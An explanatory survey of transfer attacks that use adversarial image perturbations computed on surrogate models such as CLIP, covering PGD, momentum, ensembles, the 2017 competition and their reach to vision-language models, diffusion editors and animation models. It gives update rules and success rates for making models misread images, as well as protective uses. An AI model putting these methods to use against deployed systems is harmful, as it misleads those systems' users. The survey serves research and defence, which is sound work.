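# Transfer of adversarial image perturbations from surrogate encoders such as CLIP to unseen generative models: the roles of momentum and expectation over transformation

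## Perturbations, surrogate models and the encoders inside generative models

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed so that a neural network misreads the image while a person notices little or nothing. Researchers first studied these perturbations on image classifiers, which assign each image a label from a fixed list. The technique is now also used on systems that answer questions about images, edit them or turn them into video. Often the person computing the perturbation has no access to the target system, so they compute it on another model whose weights they can download and hope that it also works on the target, an effect called transfer. Two additions to the computation are meant to improve transfer. Momentum accumulates the gradients of earlier steps, and expectation over transformation (EOT) averages over random changes to the image, such as crops or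 compression.

### Budget, access and aim

The image x is a list of numbers giving the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel, and δ is the perturbation added to it, so the receiving model gets x + δ. The budget ε caps the change to any single number, so |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i (usually written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε). Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so papers quote budgets as fractions such as 16/255, which allows each value to move up or down by 16 levels, about 6 per cent of the range. The cap is only a rough measure of visibility, because a 16-level perturbation that is invisible in foliage can show in a clear sky.

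With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how much the model's error would change if a given pixel value rose slightly. A black-box attacker works without weights or gradients, but definitions vary in what else is available. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, define a black-box attacker as one who can still observe the model's outputs. A pure transfer attack doesn't require those outputs. The attacker optimises the image on a surrogate model, or on an ensemble of them, and sends the result to an unseen model without having queried that model. Success rates for transfer attacks and query-based attacks are hard to compare, because an attacker who can query the model can also discard images that fail.

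A targeted perturbation aims to cause one chosen wrong result, while an untargeted one aims to cause any wrong result. Untargeted success can be trivial. Wiyatno and colleagues give the example of a classifier that confuses a Siberian husky with an Alaskan malamute, which is a harmless error.

### The sign update and PGD

Training a network changes its weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. An attack leaves the weights alone and changes the image to raise the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this in a single step:

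δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here L is the loss, y the correct label and ∇ₓ L the gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel value moves up or down by the full budget. At ε = 0.007, this changed one classifier's label for an image from "panda" to "gibbon".

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why small perturbations can have large effects. If a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have average magnitude m, then changing each input by ε, with signs that match the weights, shifts the sum by εmn. This shift grows with the number of inputs, even though each input still changes by only ε. Random noise raises some terms and lowers others, so its expected effect is zero. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 inputs, so with weights of equal size, the matched perturbation shifts the sum roughly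 390 times (√n) as far as a typical random one with the same ε. Deep networks are not linear, however, and when Wiyatno and colleagues reviewed this explanation and its rivals five years later, they still considered the cause an open question.

One large step follows a gradient that is accurate only near the starting image. The iterated form takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as projected gradient descent (PGD):

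xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the projection Π moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. Implementations also clip values to the range an image file can hold. For a targeted attack, y becomes the wrong label the attacker wants, and the plus sign becomes a minus because the attack now minimizes the loss.

Take four pixel values partway through a run with ε = 16/255 and α = 4/255, counted in levels:

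| Original value | Current value | Gradient | After the step | After projection and clipping | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 134 | +0.003 | 138 | 136 | +16 |
| 250 | 253 | +0.0001 | 257 | 255 | +5 |
| 7 | 2 | −0.02 | −2 | 0 | −7 |
| 64 | 54 | +0.4 | 58 | 58 | −6 |

The first value reaches the limit set by the budget, the second and third reach the ends of the brightness scale, and the fourth moves back after an earlier step in the other direction. The fourth value's gradient is 4,000 times that of the second, yet both took a step of the same size. So a gradient entry close to zero still produces a full-sized step, even though its sign may be little better than random.

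Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points inside the perturbation budget, up to 100,000 times for a single image. The final losses were tightly clustered, but the perturbations were far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees to one another. Mądry and colleagues took the clustering as evidence that PGD is about as strong as any attack that uses only gradients. The distance between the perturbations matters more for transfer, because it shows that many quite different perturbations do nearly equally well on the surrogate, and the surrogate's loss can't be used to pick out those that will also work on other models.

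A generative model usually has no label y on which to base the loss, so an attack can use a feature-matching objective, which computes the loss on vectors inside the network. Wiyatno and colleagues describe an early version by Sabour and co-workers, who minimised ‖f(x + δ) − f(x*)‖², where f is an intermediate layer of a classifier and x* is a picture of something else. The perturbed image looks like x to a person but resembles x* at that layer. The untargeted version maximises ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² and needs no second picture. Any encoder with public weights can supply f, and CLIP is a common choice.

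### What a CLIP vector holds

CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI published in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs, runs every image and every text through its encoder and scales the resulting vectors to length one. The dot product of image vector i and text vector j is then their cosine similarity sᵢⱼ. For image i the loss is

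−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ / τ) ]

which is small when the image's own text scores far above all the others. A matching term does the same for each text against all images, and the training minimises the average of the two. The temperature τ, which the model learns along the way, controls how sharply differences in similarity count. With the batch of 32,768 that Radford and colleagues used, each step sets 32,768 true pairs against more than a billion false ones.

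This training rewards features that help distinguish one caption from another, and captions name objects, scenes and styles far more often than they give details such as the angle of a chair leg. Consistent with this, CLIP reached 76.2 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images, but did poorly at counting objects and judging the distance to the nearest car.

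Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, trained a generator, part of a system they call unCLIP, to produce pictures from CLIP image vectors. They ran it repeatedly on the same vector to see what the vector contained, since whatever stays constant across the outputs must be in it. A clock in a painting, the painting's surrealist style and the colour gradients of a logo stayed constant, while smaller details varied. They also used a picture of an apple with overlaid text, for which CLIP gave "iPod" 99.98 per cent and "Granny Smith" 0.02 per cent. The generator still drew apples from that vector, and never an iPod. A perturbation can therefore make CLIP favour a different caption while leaving the original content in the vector, where a generative model may pick it up, so label scores can overstate an attack's success.

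Resolution sets another limit. Standard CLIP encoders take images of 224 × 224 pixels (Radford and colleagues also trained one at 336), so the software first shrinks larger photographs. Shrinking removes fine detail, including part of any perturbation contained in it.

### Three receiving systems

A vision-language model uses an encoder, a connector and a language model to answer in text about an image. In LLaVA, an early open design introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), the encoder g is CLIP's image encoder. It outputs a grid of vectors Z = g(x), one for each patch of the image x. The connector is a single matrix W that maps the grid to H = W·Z, vectors of the same length as the language model's word embeddings. The language model processes these vectors in sequence with the words of the question. An attacker perturbs only the pixels, but can compute the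 loss on either Z or the words of the answer. A loss on Z requires only the encoder, while a loss on the answer requires gradients through all three parts and ties the perturbation to one particular language model.

Some evidence suggests that an encoder's faults carry over to models built on it, even without an attack. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) collected pairs of visibly different images whose CLIP vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.95, and posed simple questions about the differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7 per cent correctly. LLaVA-1.5 scored below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and its weaknesses correlated with CLIP's at above 0.7. That correlation is based on nine question categories and models from 2023, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for any exact figure.

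Liu and colleagues kept the CLIP weights frozen when they trained LLaVA, so anyone who optimises a perturbation against the same public CLIP has white-box access to LLaVA's image encoder. Much of what might be called transfer to LLaVA is therefore partly a white-box attack, and its success is weak evidence about systems with a different encoder. Newer models have moved away from the frozen encoder. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how the developers of Qwen2.5-VL first trained its encoder with a CLIP-style objective and then trained the encoder, connector and language model together. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the successor to Qwen2.5-VL starts from SigLIP-2, a later relative of CLIP, and continues to train it on images of varying resolution. The model also merges each 2 × 2 block of patches into one token and feeds features from several encoder layers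 into several layers of the language model. SigLIP-2 variants take the first nine places in the ranking of *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). Current encoders are still related to CLIP, but the original OpenAI weights match them less and less closely.

Latent diffusion editors use an encoder E to compress the photograph x into a smaller grid z = E(x), called the latent. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes this design, on which Stable Diffusion is based. With a downsampling factor of 8, for example, a 512 × 512 image becomes a 64 × 64 grid. The encoder is part of a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to reconstruct the image from the latent, so z has to keep information about appearance that a CLIP vector can discard. A second network, the denoiser,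 learns to remove noise from latents, and a decoder turns the cleaned latent back into pixels. The written instruction guides the denoiser through cross-attention, which lets each position in the image grid draw on the most relevant parts of the text.

The photograph can enter this process as an extra input attached to the noisy grid, or as the starting point itself, with noise n mixed in:

zₜ = √āₜ · E(x) + √(1 − āₜ) · n

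The factor āₜ lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the noise grows. A perturbation can act on the encoding, by moving E(x + δ) away from E(x), or on the denoising, by raising the denoiser's training loss for the perturbed latent. When an edit starts from the photograph, the displacement in the latent is multiplied by √āₜ and fresh noise is added, so a heavy edit weakens a perturbation that acts on the encoding.

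A Stable Diffusion editor encodes the instruction with CLIP's text encoder and the photograph with the VAE. It doesn't use CLIP's image encoder, so a perturbation computed on that encoder can affect the edit only if it also happens to displace the VAE latent, and the CLIP objective has no term for this. By contrast, unCLIP's generator takes the CLIP image vector as direct input.

Image-to-video models can combine both routes and add another. *DORMANT* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes models that animate a photograph of a person to follow a given sequence of poses. A VAE encoder supplies the latent, a semantic encoder, often CLIP's, supplies the general content through cross-attention, and a detail encoder, ReferenceNet, supplies clothing, face and texture. ReferenceNet is a copy of the Stable Diffusion denoiser trained further on video frames of people. The video denoiser merges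 these features and has extra layers that attend across frames to keep the motion coherent. A perturbation can target any of the three encoders. It can also target the generated frames, to make them differ from the photograph or from one another, but the optimiser then has to run the denoiser as well. Zhou and colleagues consider CLIP alone insufficient here, because its input resolution is low and its training to match images with captions leaves out detail. ReferenceNet is typical of human animation models, and other video generators do not use it.

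### Two uses and how to measure them

An attacker can use a transferable perturbation to make a vision-language model describe something that is not in the picture. The owner of a photograph can use one for protection, adding it before posting so that editing, imitation or animation comes out badly. Both uses rely on the same optimisation, but in the protection literature the "attacker" is the person who misuses the photograph. The protector has the harder job. In the threat model of Zhou and colleagues, the misuser knows that protections exist, can process the image first, and picks a generator that the protector has not been able to examine. The protector also cannot recall and improve an image that has already been posted.

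The usual measure for attacks that try to mislead a model is the attack success rate, the share of perturbed images for which the unseen model gives the intended wrong result. Free-text answers have to be judged, often by another language model that compares the answer with the target description and returns a verdict or a score. The rate depends on the judging rule, since an answer that mentions the target object only in passing may pass one threshold and fail another. The measure for perturbations that protect a photograph against editing is the edit success rate, the share of edits that carry out the instruction, and a lower rate means better protection. Both measures need the same test on unaltered images as a baseline, because models misdescribe and fail to edit some of those too.

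Three distances measure damage to the output:

- LPIPS compares two images through the internal features of a pretrained network and tracks human judgements of similarity better than pixel differences do.
- FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares the mean and spread of such features between two sets of images.
- FVD (Fréchet Video Distance) does the same for sets of video clips, with features from a video network.

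Higher values mean worse output and therefore better protection for the owner. Zhou and colleagues also apply LPIPS to the input, penalising any perturbation that changes the photograph by more than 0.1 on that scale. Across the eight animation methods they tested, unprotected photographs already gave an average FID of about 66 and an average FVD of about 382, so protection has to be judged by the rise above those values. Even a large rise does not show that the person has become unrecognisable, because a smeared, flickering video can score very badly on all three metrics and still show a familiar face.

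## 2013 to 2018: transfer between classifiers, and what momentum added

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) first reported both adversarial perturbations and their transfer between networks. The researchers searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network mislabel it. Some other networks also made mistakes on the perturbed images, although the researchers thought it natural to expect the exact pattern of pixels to be an accident of one training run.

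Their most informative test used MNIST, small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. They split the 60,000 training images in half. They trained networks A and B, which differ in their layer sizes, on the first half and network C, which has the same layout as A, on the second. All three misclassified about 2 per cent of ordinary test images.

| Change to the test images | Size | Errors by A | Errors by B | Errors by C |
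|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest perturbation for A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| The perturbation for A, enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Size here is the root-mean-square change per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Noise of the same size did almost nothing, so the effect must depend on the direction of the change. Size also mattered, because a search for the smallest perturbation stops just across A's decision boundary, the surface in image space where the network's label changes, and C's boundary often lies a little farther out.

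Perturbations transfer better between networks that differ only in their random seed. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve such networks on MNIST and averaged their outputs. Perturbations designed to fool the whole group gave the averaged output an error rate of 91.1 per cent, and those designed to fool just one member still gave it an error rate of 87.9 per cent.

### Attacks on remote classifiers

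Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, turned transfer against classifiers that they could reach only over the internet, and that returned a label for each image and nothing more. They started with a small set of pictures, for instance ten of each digit, sent it to the service for labelling, and trained a local substitute on the answers. For each picture x they then made a new one,

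x + λ · sign(∇ₓ F_c(x))

where F_c is the substitute's score for the label c that the service had returned, and λ is a step size. The new pictures went back to the service for labelling, and the cycle repeated. Because each new picture lies in the direction in which the substitute's output changes fastest, a limited number of queries goes to the places where the two models' boundaries are most likely to differ. Perturbations computed on the finished substitute caused a classifier hosted by MetaMind to err on 84.24 per cent of images. For classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google the rates were 96.19 and 88.94 per cent.

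The substitutes for Amazon and Google were simple logistic regressions, and *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that the services used techniques unknown to the attacker. So a perturbation can transfer between different kinds of model. But each substitute had learned to copy its target, so these rates are a poor guide to surrogates that someone else trained for another purpose, such as OpenAI's CLIP.

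### Errors transfer, chosen labels mostly don't

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) made adversarial images without querying the target model. They used five public ImageNet classifiers: three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They chose 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly, optimised perturbations for 100 steps on one network at a time, and tested the resulting images on the other four.

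In the untargeted attack, the unseen networks labelled only 5 to 39 per cent of the images correctly. For the targeted attack, Liu and colleagues chose labels far in meaning from the true ones. The surrogate gave the chosen label every time, but the unseen networks gave it for only 0 to 4 per cent of the images. The perturbations were large, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 brightness levels, whereas a 16/255 budget allows at most 16. Perturbations below 2 levels also fooled the surrogate but transferred badly.

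Untargeted attacks transfer more easily than targeted ones partly because any of 999 wrong labels will do. Liu and colleagues also took a flat slice through the space of images, spanned by VGG-16's gradient and a random direction, and recorded which labels each network gave there. No network gave more than 21 of the 1,000 labels. A single gradient step moves along one line in such a slice, so it can't reach most target labels.

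Chosen labels began to transfer when Liu and colleagues optimised perturbations on four networks together and tested them on the fifth. The held-out network gave the target label for 11 to 46 per cent of the images, depending on which network was held out, though the perturbations had grown to about 30 levels. Untargeted perturbations from the ensembles were smaller than before, at about 17 levels, and left the held-out network correct on at most 6 per cent of images. Liu and colleagues also uploaded images to Clarifai, a commercial service with its own list of labels, whose models and training data were unknown. They judged that 18 per cent of the targeted images from an ensemble received a label close to the target, compared with 2 per cent of those from VGG-16 alone.

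### Why a perturbation transfers

The simplest explanation is that the gradients of different models partly agree. Write g for the surrogate's gradient at x and h for the unseen model's. For a small perturbation, the unseen loss changes by about Σᵢ δᵢhᵢ. With the surrogate's sign step, δ = ε · sign(g), this becomes

ΔL ≈ ε · Σᵢ sign(gᵢ) · hᵢ = ε · ‖h‖₁ · (2a − 1)

where ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of h, and a is the share of that sum at pixel values where g and h have the same sign. The unseen loss rises whenever a exceeds one half. At a = 1 the step is as good as a white-box one. At a = 0.55 it has a tenth of the white-box effect, and the budget has to be ten times as large for the same rise, as long as the linear approximation holds. This fits the finding that perturbations only just large enough for the surrogate do little elsewhere.

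In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues stated that, to transfer, a perturbation needs a positive dot product with the unseen network's gradient and a large enough ε. They used this condition to argue against the suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial images might sit in tiny pockets, scattered through the space of images like the rational numbers among the reals. Such pockets would not explain why two networks fail on the same image.

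Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same data all resemble one linear classifier, which would explain why their gradients agree. They tested this by applying perturbations made on a deep network to two shallow ones, a softmax classifier, which is linear, and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds only near stored examples. When both the deep network and the shallow one were wrong, the softmax classifier chose the same wrong label as the deep network 84.6 per cent of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3 per cent of the time. Guessing among the nine wrong classes would produce a match about 11 per cent of the time. The result supports a linear component, but the RBF network's agreement was also well above chance and needs another explanation.

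Liu and colleagues measured the angles between the gradients of their five ImageNet networks, found cosines close to zero, and concluded that the alignment seen on small datasets doesn't hold for large models. That conclusion is too strong, because a cosine near zero can still be well above chance in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.0026 in absolute value, so a cosine of 0.05 would be some twenty times as large. With a large perturbation budget, such a weak alignment may be enough for an attack to transfer.

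A common part in different networks' gradients would also explain why ensembles help. Suppose each network's gradient is the sum of this common part and an individual part, and the individual parts are equally large and unrelated to one another. If any two gradients have a cosine of 0.05, the average over four surrogates has a cosine of about 0.09 with the gradient of a fifth network, because averaging partly cancels the individual parts. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) gives some visual support for the common part. Averaging perturbations of one image over many networks reduced the noise and revealed recognisable shapes, in one case a frog.

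However, a gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of an image, and transferable perturbations travel farther. Tramèr and colleagues' 2017 hypothesis of shared subspaces concerns these larger distances. If many independent directions lead each network to an error, two networks need to share only some of them for perturbations to transfer. Mądry and colleagues' restarts ended in nearly perpendicular perturbations of similar strength, which suggests that there are many such directions. Liu and colleagues drew the decision boundaries of their five networks on one slice around a photograph of an anemone fish, and the boundaries lined up well. Along VGG-16's gradient, the first wrong label from all three ResNets was "orange". VGG-16 also had a small hole in its region of correct answers that no other network shared. A perturbation that ends in such a hole fools the surrogate but doesn't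 transfer. These results are suggestive, but they come from a single photograph.

In 2019, Ilyas and co-workers proposed instead that the perturbations contain real information about the wrong class. They perturbed images towards a target class, relabelled them with that class and trained a new network on the result. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) reports that this network reached up to 63.3 per cent accuracy on the original test images of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The training labels looked wrong to a person, so the network must have learned from the perturbations. On this view, networks trained on similar data rely on the same faint patterns, which predict the class well but can be overwritten by a small perturbation.

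The experiment is good evidence that perturbations carry such patterns, but weaker evidence that the patterns account for most transfer. A perturbation built from real features of the target class should make other networks choose that class, but in tests by Liu and colleagues, perturbations made with a single surrogate did so for at most 4 per cent of images. Both results can be right, because a network can learn a faint pattern from thousands of training images, while an attack has to succeed on a single image.

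Transfer also depends on the surrogate. Demontis and co-workers argued in 2019 that less complex surrogates, with smoother losses, yield perturbations that transfer better. Earlier results from Szegedy and colleagues seem to support this. Two of their linear classifiers differed only in the strength of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Perturbations from the moderately penalised classifier caused error rates of 35.9, 27.3 and 9.8 per cent on three other networks, while those from the heavily penalised one caused 48.1, 47 and 34.4 per cent. The heavily penalised classifier transferred better even though it was less accurate, with a 20 per cent error rate on clean test images against 9.4 per cent. But its perturbations were also larger, with an average size of 0.14 against 0.1, which may account for some or all of the difference.

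These accounts are compatible. A small step transfers when a > ½, and common features and smooth surrogates are reasons why that condition might be met.

### More steps, less transfer

By 2017 researchers knew that iterated attacks beat the single-step sign attack on the surrogate but often lost to it on other models. Dong, Liao and colleagues measured this in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), using four ordinary ImageNet classifiers, three from the Inception family and one ResNet. With Inception v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, one step fooled the surrogate on 72.3 per cent of images and Inception v4 on 28.2 per cent. Ten steps fooled the surrogate on every image but Inception v4 on only 22.8 per cent. The single step transferred better in ten of the twelve pairings of surrogate and unseen model. As the number of steps rose from one to ten, the plain iterated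 attack's success on unseen models gradually fell.

Dong and colleagues describe a single long step as underfitting, because it often fails to cross even the surrogate's decision boundary. They describe many short steps as overfitting, because the steps follow the surrogate's loss so closely that they can end in places like VGG-16's hole, where only the surrogate misclassifies the image.

### The momentum update

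Their remedy came from the training of networks, where momentum is an old technique for getting through narrow valleys and past small bumps in the loss. The momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM) starts from x₀ = x and g₀ = 0, and repeats two lines T times:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁), with α = ε/T

The first line divides the new gradient by the sum of its absolute values, so that every step contributes equally to the running total. Dong and colleagues had noticed that the gradient's length varied a good deal from step to step, which doesn't affect a plain sign attack but would give some steps more weight in a sum. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total is kept. At μ = 0 the method is the plain iterated attack, and at μ = 1 the total is the unweighted sum of all gradients so far. The second line moves every pixel value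 by α in the direction of the total's sign. Since α = ε/T, T steps change each pixel value by at most ε, and the image stays within the budget without projection. The targeted version changes the label and the sign as in PGD.

Take one pixel value with a budget of 16 levels and four steps of 4 levels each. Its normalised gradients are +0.6, −0.2, +0.6 and −0.2. (In a real image these entries would be far smaller, since the absolute values of all of them sum to 1, but only the sign of the total matters.)

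| Step | Gradient | Plain step | Change so far | Total with μ = 1 | Momentum step | Change so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.6 | +4 | +4 | 0.6 | +4 | +4 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −4 | 0 | 0.4 | +4 | +8 |
| 3 | +0.6 | +4 | +4 | 1.0 | +4 | +12 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −4 | 0 | 0.8 | +4 | +16 |

The plain sign steps cancel and the pixel ends where it began, even though the gradients towards an increase are three times as large as those towards a decrease. This happens because the sign function gives weak and strong gradients the same weight. Momentum adds the gradients before taking the sign, so the stronger ones set the direction and the pixel reaches the edge of its budget.

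With the same numbers, μ = 0.5 gives totals of 0.6, 0.1, 0.65 and 0.125, which are all still positive. At μ = 0.25, the second total is −0.05 and the steps cancel again. At μ = 2, each gradient counts twice as much as the one after it. In a ten-step run, the first gradient would have 512 times the weight of the last, and later gradients would hardly change the attack's direction. Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, with Inception v3 as the surrogate. Success on the unseen models rose to a single peak near μ = 1 and then fell.

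Momentum is harmful when the update should follow a reversal in the gradient, for instance because the pixel has passed its best value. The accumulated gradient then keeps pushing the pixel the wrong way for some steps. This did negligible harm on the surrogates, where success stayed between 98.5 and 100 per cent.

### What momentum was worth

All scores in this and the following parts of the section come from ImageNet classifiers of that period and are not direct evidence about today's encoders or generators. They are still useful for comparing methods under equal conditions.

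Dong and colleagues used 1,000 images, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps for the iterated attacks. They used each of the four ordinary classifiers in turn as the surrogate. They also added three targets trained with ensemble adversarial training, which mixes perturbed images from several models into the training data. The untargeted success rates, averaged over the pairings, were as follows:

| Attack | On the surrogate | On unseen ordinary classifiers | On unseen adversarially trained classifiers |
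|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 65.4% | 28.6% | 10.6% |
| Iterated, no momentum | 99.5% | 24.2% | 7.0% |
| Iterated, with momentum | 99.5% | 52.4% | 17.0% |

Adding momentum to the iterated attack raised its success rate in every pairing of classifiers and about doubled the average, with almost no extra computation. For attacks transferred from Inception v3 to Inception v4, for example, the rate rose from 22.8 to 48.8 per cent. Most of the attacks still failed against the adversarially trained classifiers.

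Momentum improves transfer, but the reason is less certain. Dong and colleagues found that successive updates point in more similar directions with momentum than without, and suggest that the steadier path carries the image past the exceptional regions of the surrogate. They also mention that momentum may help because steps that don't cancel leave a larger perturbation, and larger perturbations transfer better. In the one-pixel example, both methods have a budget of 16 levels, but the plain attack ends up using none of it. The comparison therefore held the allowed change per pixel equal, but probably not the actual change.

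The momentum attack's advantage can't come from size alone, though. In the table, the single-step attack transfers only about half as well, even though it moves practically every pixel by the full budget and its perturbation is therefore about as large as allowed. The direction that momentum finds must be better than the direction of the first gradient. Separating the effects of direction and size on the gain over the plain iterated attack would require a comparison at equal root-mean-square change, which these experiments don't include.

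### Combining several surrogates

An ensemble attack has to merge the outputs of its surrogates somewhere. Liu and colleagues had averaged the predicted probabilities. Dong and colleagues compared this with averaging the losses and with averaging the logits, the raw class scores from which a classifier computes its probabilities. In the last method the fused score is l(x) = Σₖ wₖ · lₖ(x), with weights wₖ that sum to 1, and the attack treats l as the output of one large network. They optimised on three of the ordinary classifiers with momentum and tested on the fourth:

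| Held-out classifier | Logits | Probabilities | Losses | Logits, no momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 87.9% | 83.3% | 81.9% | 72.1% |
| Inception v4 | 81.2% | 77.4% | 72.5% | 61.0% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 76.5% | 73.9% | 70.8% | 54.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 69.6% | 67.0% | 65.2% | 43.5% |

Logits won every time, by 4 to 9 percentage points over losses. Dong and colleagues report this mainly as an empirical finding, but a little algebra suggests a cause. If pₖⱼ is the probability that surrogate k gives to class j, the fused loss equals

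Σₖ wₖLₖ + log Σⱼ Πₖ (pₖⱼ)^wₖ

The first term is the average loss. The second is zero when all surrogates give the same probabilities and negative when they differ. So an untargeted attack on fused logits raises the loss more when the surrogates agree on the wrong answer. If two surrogates each give 10 per cent to the correct label "panda" and 90 per cent to "gibbon", the fused loss is 2.3. If one of them gives its 90 per cent to "orange" instead, neither wrong label has a high probability in both surrogates, so the fused network returns "panda" and the loss is close to zero. An average of the losses would be 2.3 in both cases. An error on which several networks agree seems more likely to hold for another one, though none of these experiments tested that separately.

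The last column of the table shows that combining momentum with an ensemble works better than using either alone. When the networks' logits were fused, momentum still added 16 to 26 percentage points to the success rate. Against adversarially trained classifiers, attacks that used momentum on an ensemble of six other networks succeeded 23 to 40 per cent of the time, about twice the rate without momentum.

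Targeted attacks remained weak. When Dong and colleagues tripled the perturbation budget to 48/255 and attacked six networks together, the held-out ordinary classifiers gave the chosen label for 11 to 18 per cent of images with momentum and 3 to 9 per cent without it. Adversarially trained classifiers gave the chosen label for less than 1 per cent.

### The 2017 competition

A contest at NIPS 2017, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, provided an outside test. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules. Some teams submitted programs that perturbed images within a budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 levels, and others submitted classifiers meant to withstand these attacks. The attackers could not query the classifiers. The organisers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 new images.

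Dong and colleagues' team won both attack tracks with momentum and fused logits. In the untargeted track, which had 91 entries, its score was 0.782, meaning that defences failed on about 78 per cent of its images. The runner-up scored 0.777 and the single-step baseline 0.346. The winner's lead of 0.005 does not show that momentum in particular was decisive. Against the defence most resistant to each attack, the winner succeeded on only 13.6 per cent of images and the runner-up on 34.1 per cent. An attacker facing a single unknown system might therefore have preferred the runner-up's attack.

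The team's targeted score of 0.402, ahead of 0.369 for second place, needs even more careful interpretation. The team reported that it saw no transfer of targeted perturbations, so it optimised directly on several commonly used public networks. The score must then rest largely on defenders who had built on those same networks, which makes much of it a white-box result. Every targeted attack in the contest scored zero against at least one defence. Transfer from CLIP to LLaVA is ambiguous in the same way, because LLaVA contains a frozen copy of CLIP.

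### Is transfer a form of generalisation?

Dong and colleagues end by comparing computing a perturbation to training a model. The perturbation's pixels correspond to the weights, the surrogates to the training data, and an unseen model to the test data. Momentum and larger training sets often help a model generalise, so momentum and larger ensembles should help a perturbation transfer. They offer this as a way of thinking and don't test it, but their results allow some checks.

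The ensemble results fit the analogy with training a model. Perturbations from single surrogates fooled Inception v3 on 54 to 70 per cent of images, and perturbations from the three surrogates together fooled it on 87.9 per cent. The plain attack's decline with each added step also fits, since it resembles overfitting in a model that trains for too long on too little data. The analogy also fits the poor results against adversarially trained classifiers, which differ systematically from the ordinary surrogates, as test data from another source would differ from the training data.

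The perturbation budget, ε, fits the analogy between transfer and generalisation less easily. When Dong and colleagues raised ε from 1 to 40 levels with Inception v3 as the only surrogate, success on ResNet-152 kept growing roughly linearly. By analogy, a larger ε should increase overfitting, because it gives the optimiser more freedom to fit a single training example. But a larger perturbation also disturbs the image more, which harms every model. The analogy also doesn't justify extrapolation, because statistical guarantees of generalisation assume that training and test cases come from the same source, and three related classifiers are hardly a random sample of all image models.

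The analogy between surrogate models and training data has been a useful source of ideas. In this analogy, random changes to the image are an easy way to get more data, which is one way to understand the input transformations that researchers began to add in the same years.

### Later forms of momentum

Several later methods kept the running total but changed where the attack computes the gradient. Nesterov momentum moves the image ahead along the accumulated total, to xₜ + α · μ · gₜ, and takes the gradient there, so the attack can adjust to a change in the loss before reaching it. Variance tuning, from 2021, averages the gradients at random points around the image, subtracts the gradient at the image itself, and adds the result to the gradient of the next step.

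Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, proposed two more. One looks ahead along the latest gradient instead of the accumulated total. The other, enhanced momentum, places eleven points on a line through the current image, in the direction of the previous average gradient, and adds the average of their eleven gradients to the total. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps, the average success rates on three unseen ordinary classifiers were:

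| Method | Gradients per step | Success on unseen classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated, no momentum | 1 | 18.3% |
| Momentum (MI-FGSM) | 1 | 40.9% |
| Nesterov momentum | 1 | 47.8% |
| Look-ahead along the latest gradient | 1 | 56.1% |
| Enhanced momentum | 11 | 67.4% |

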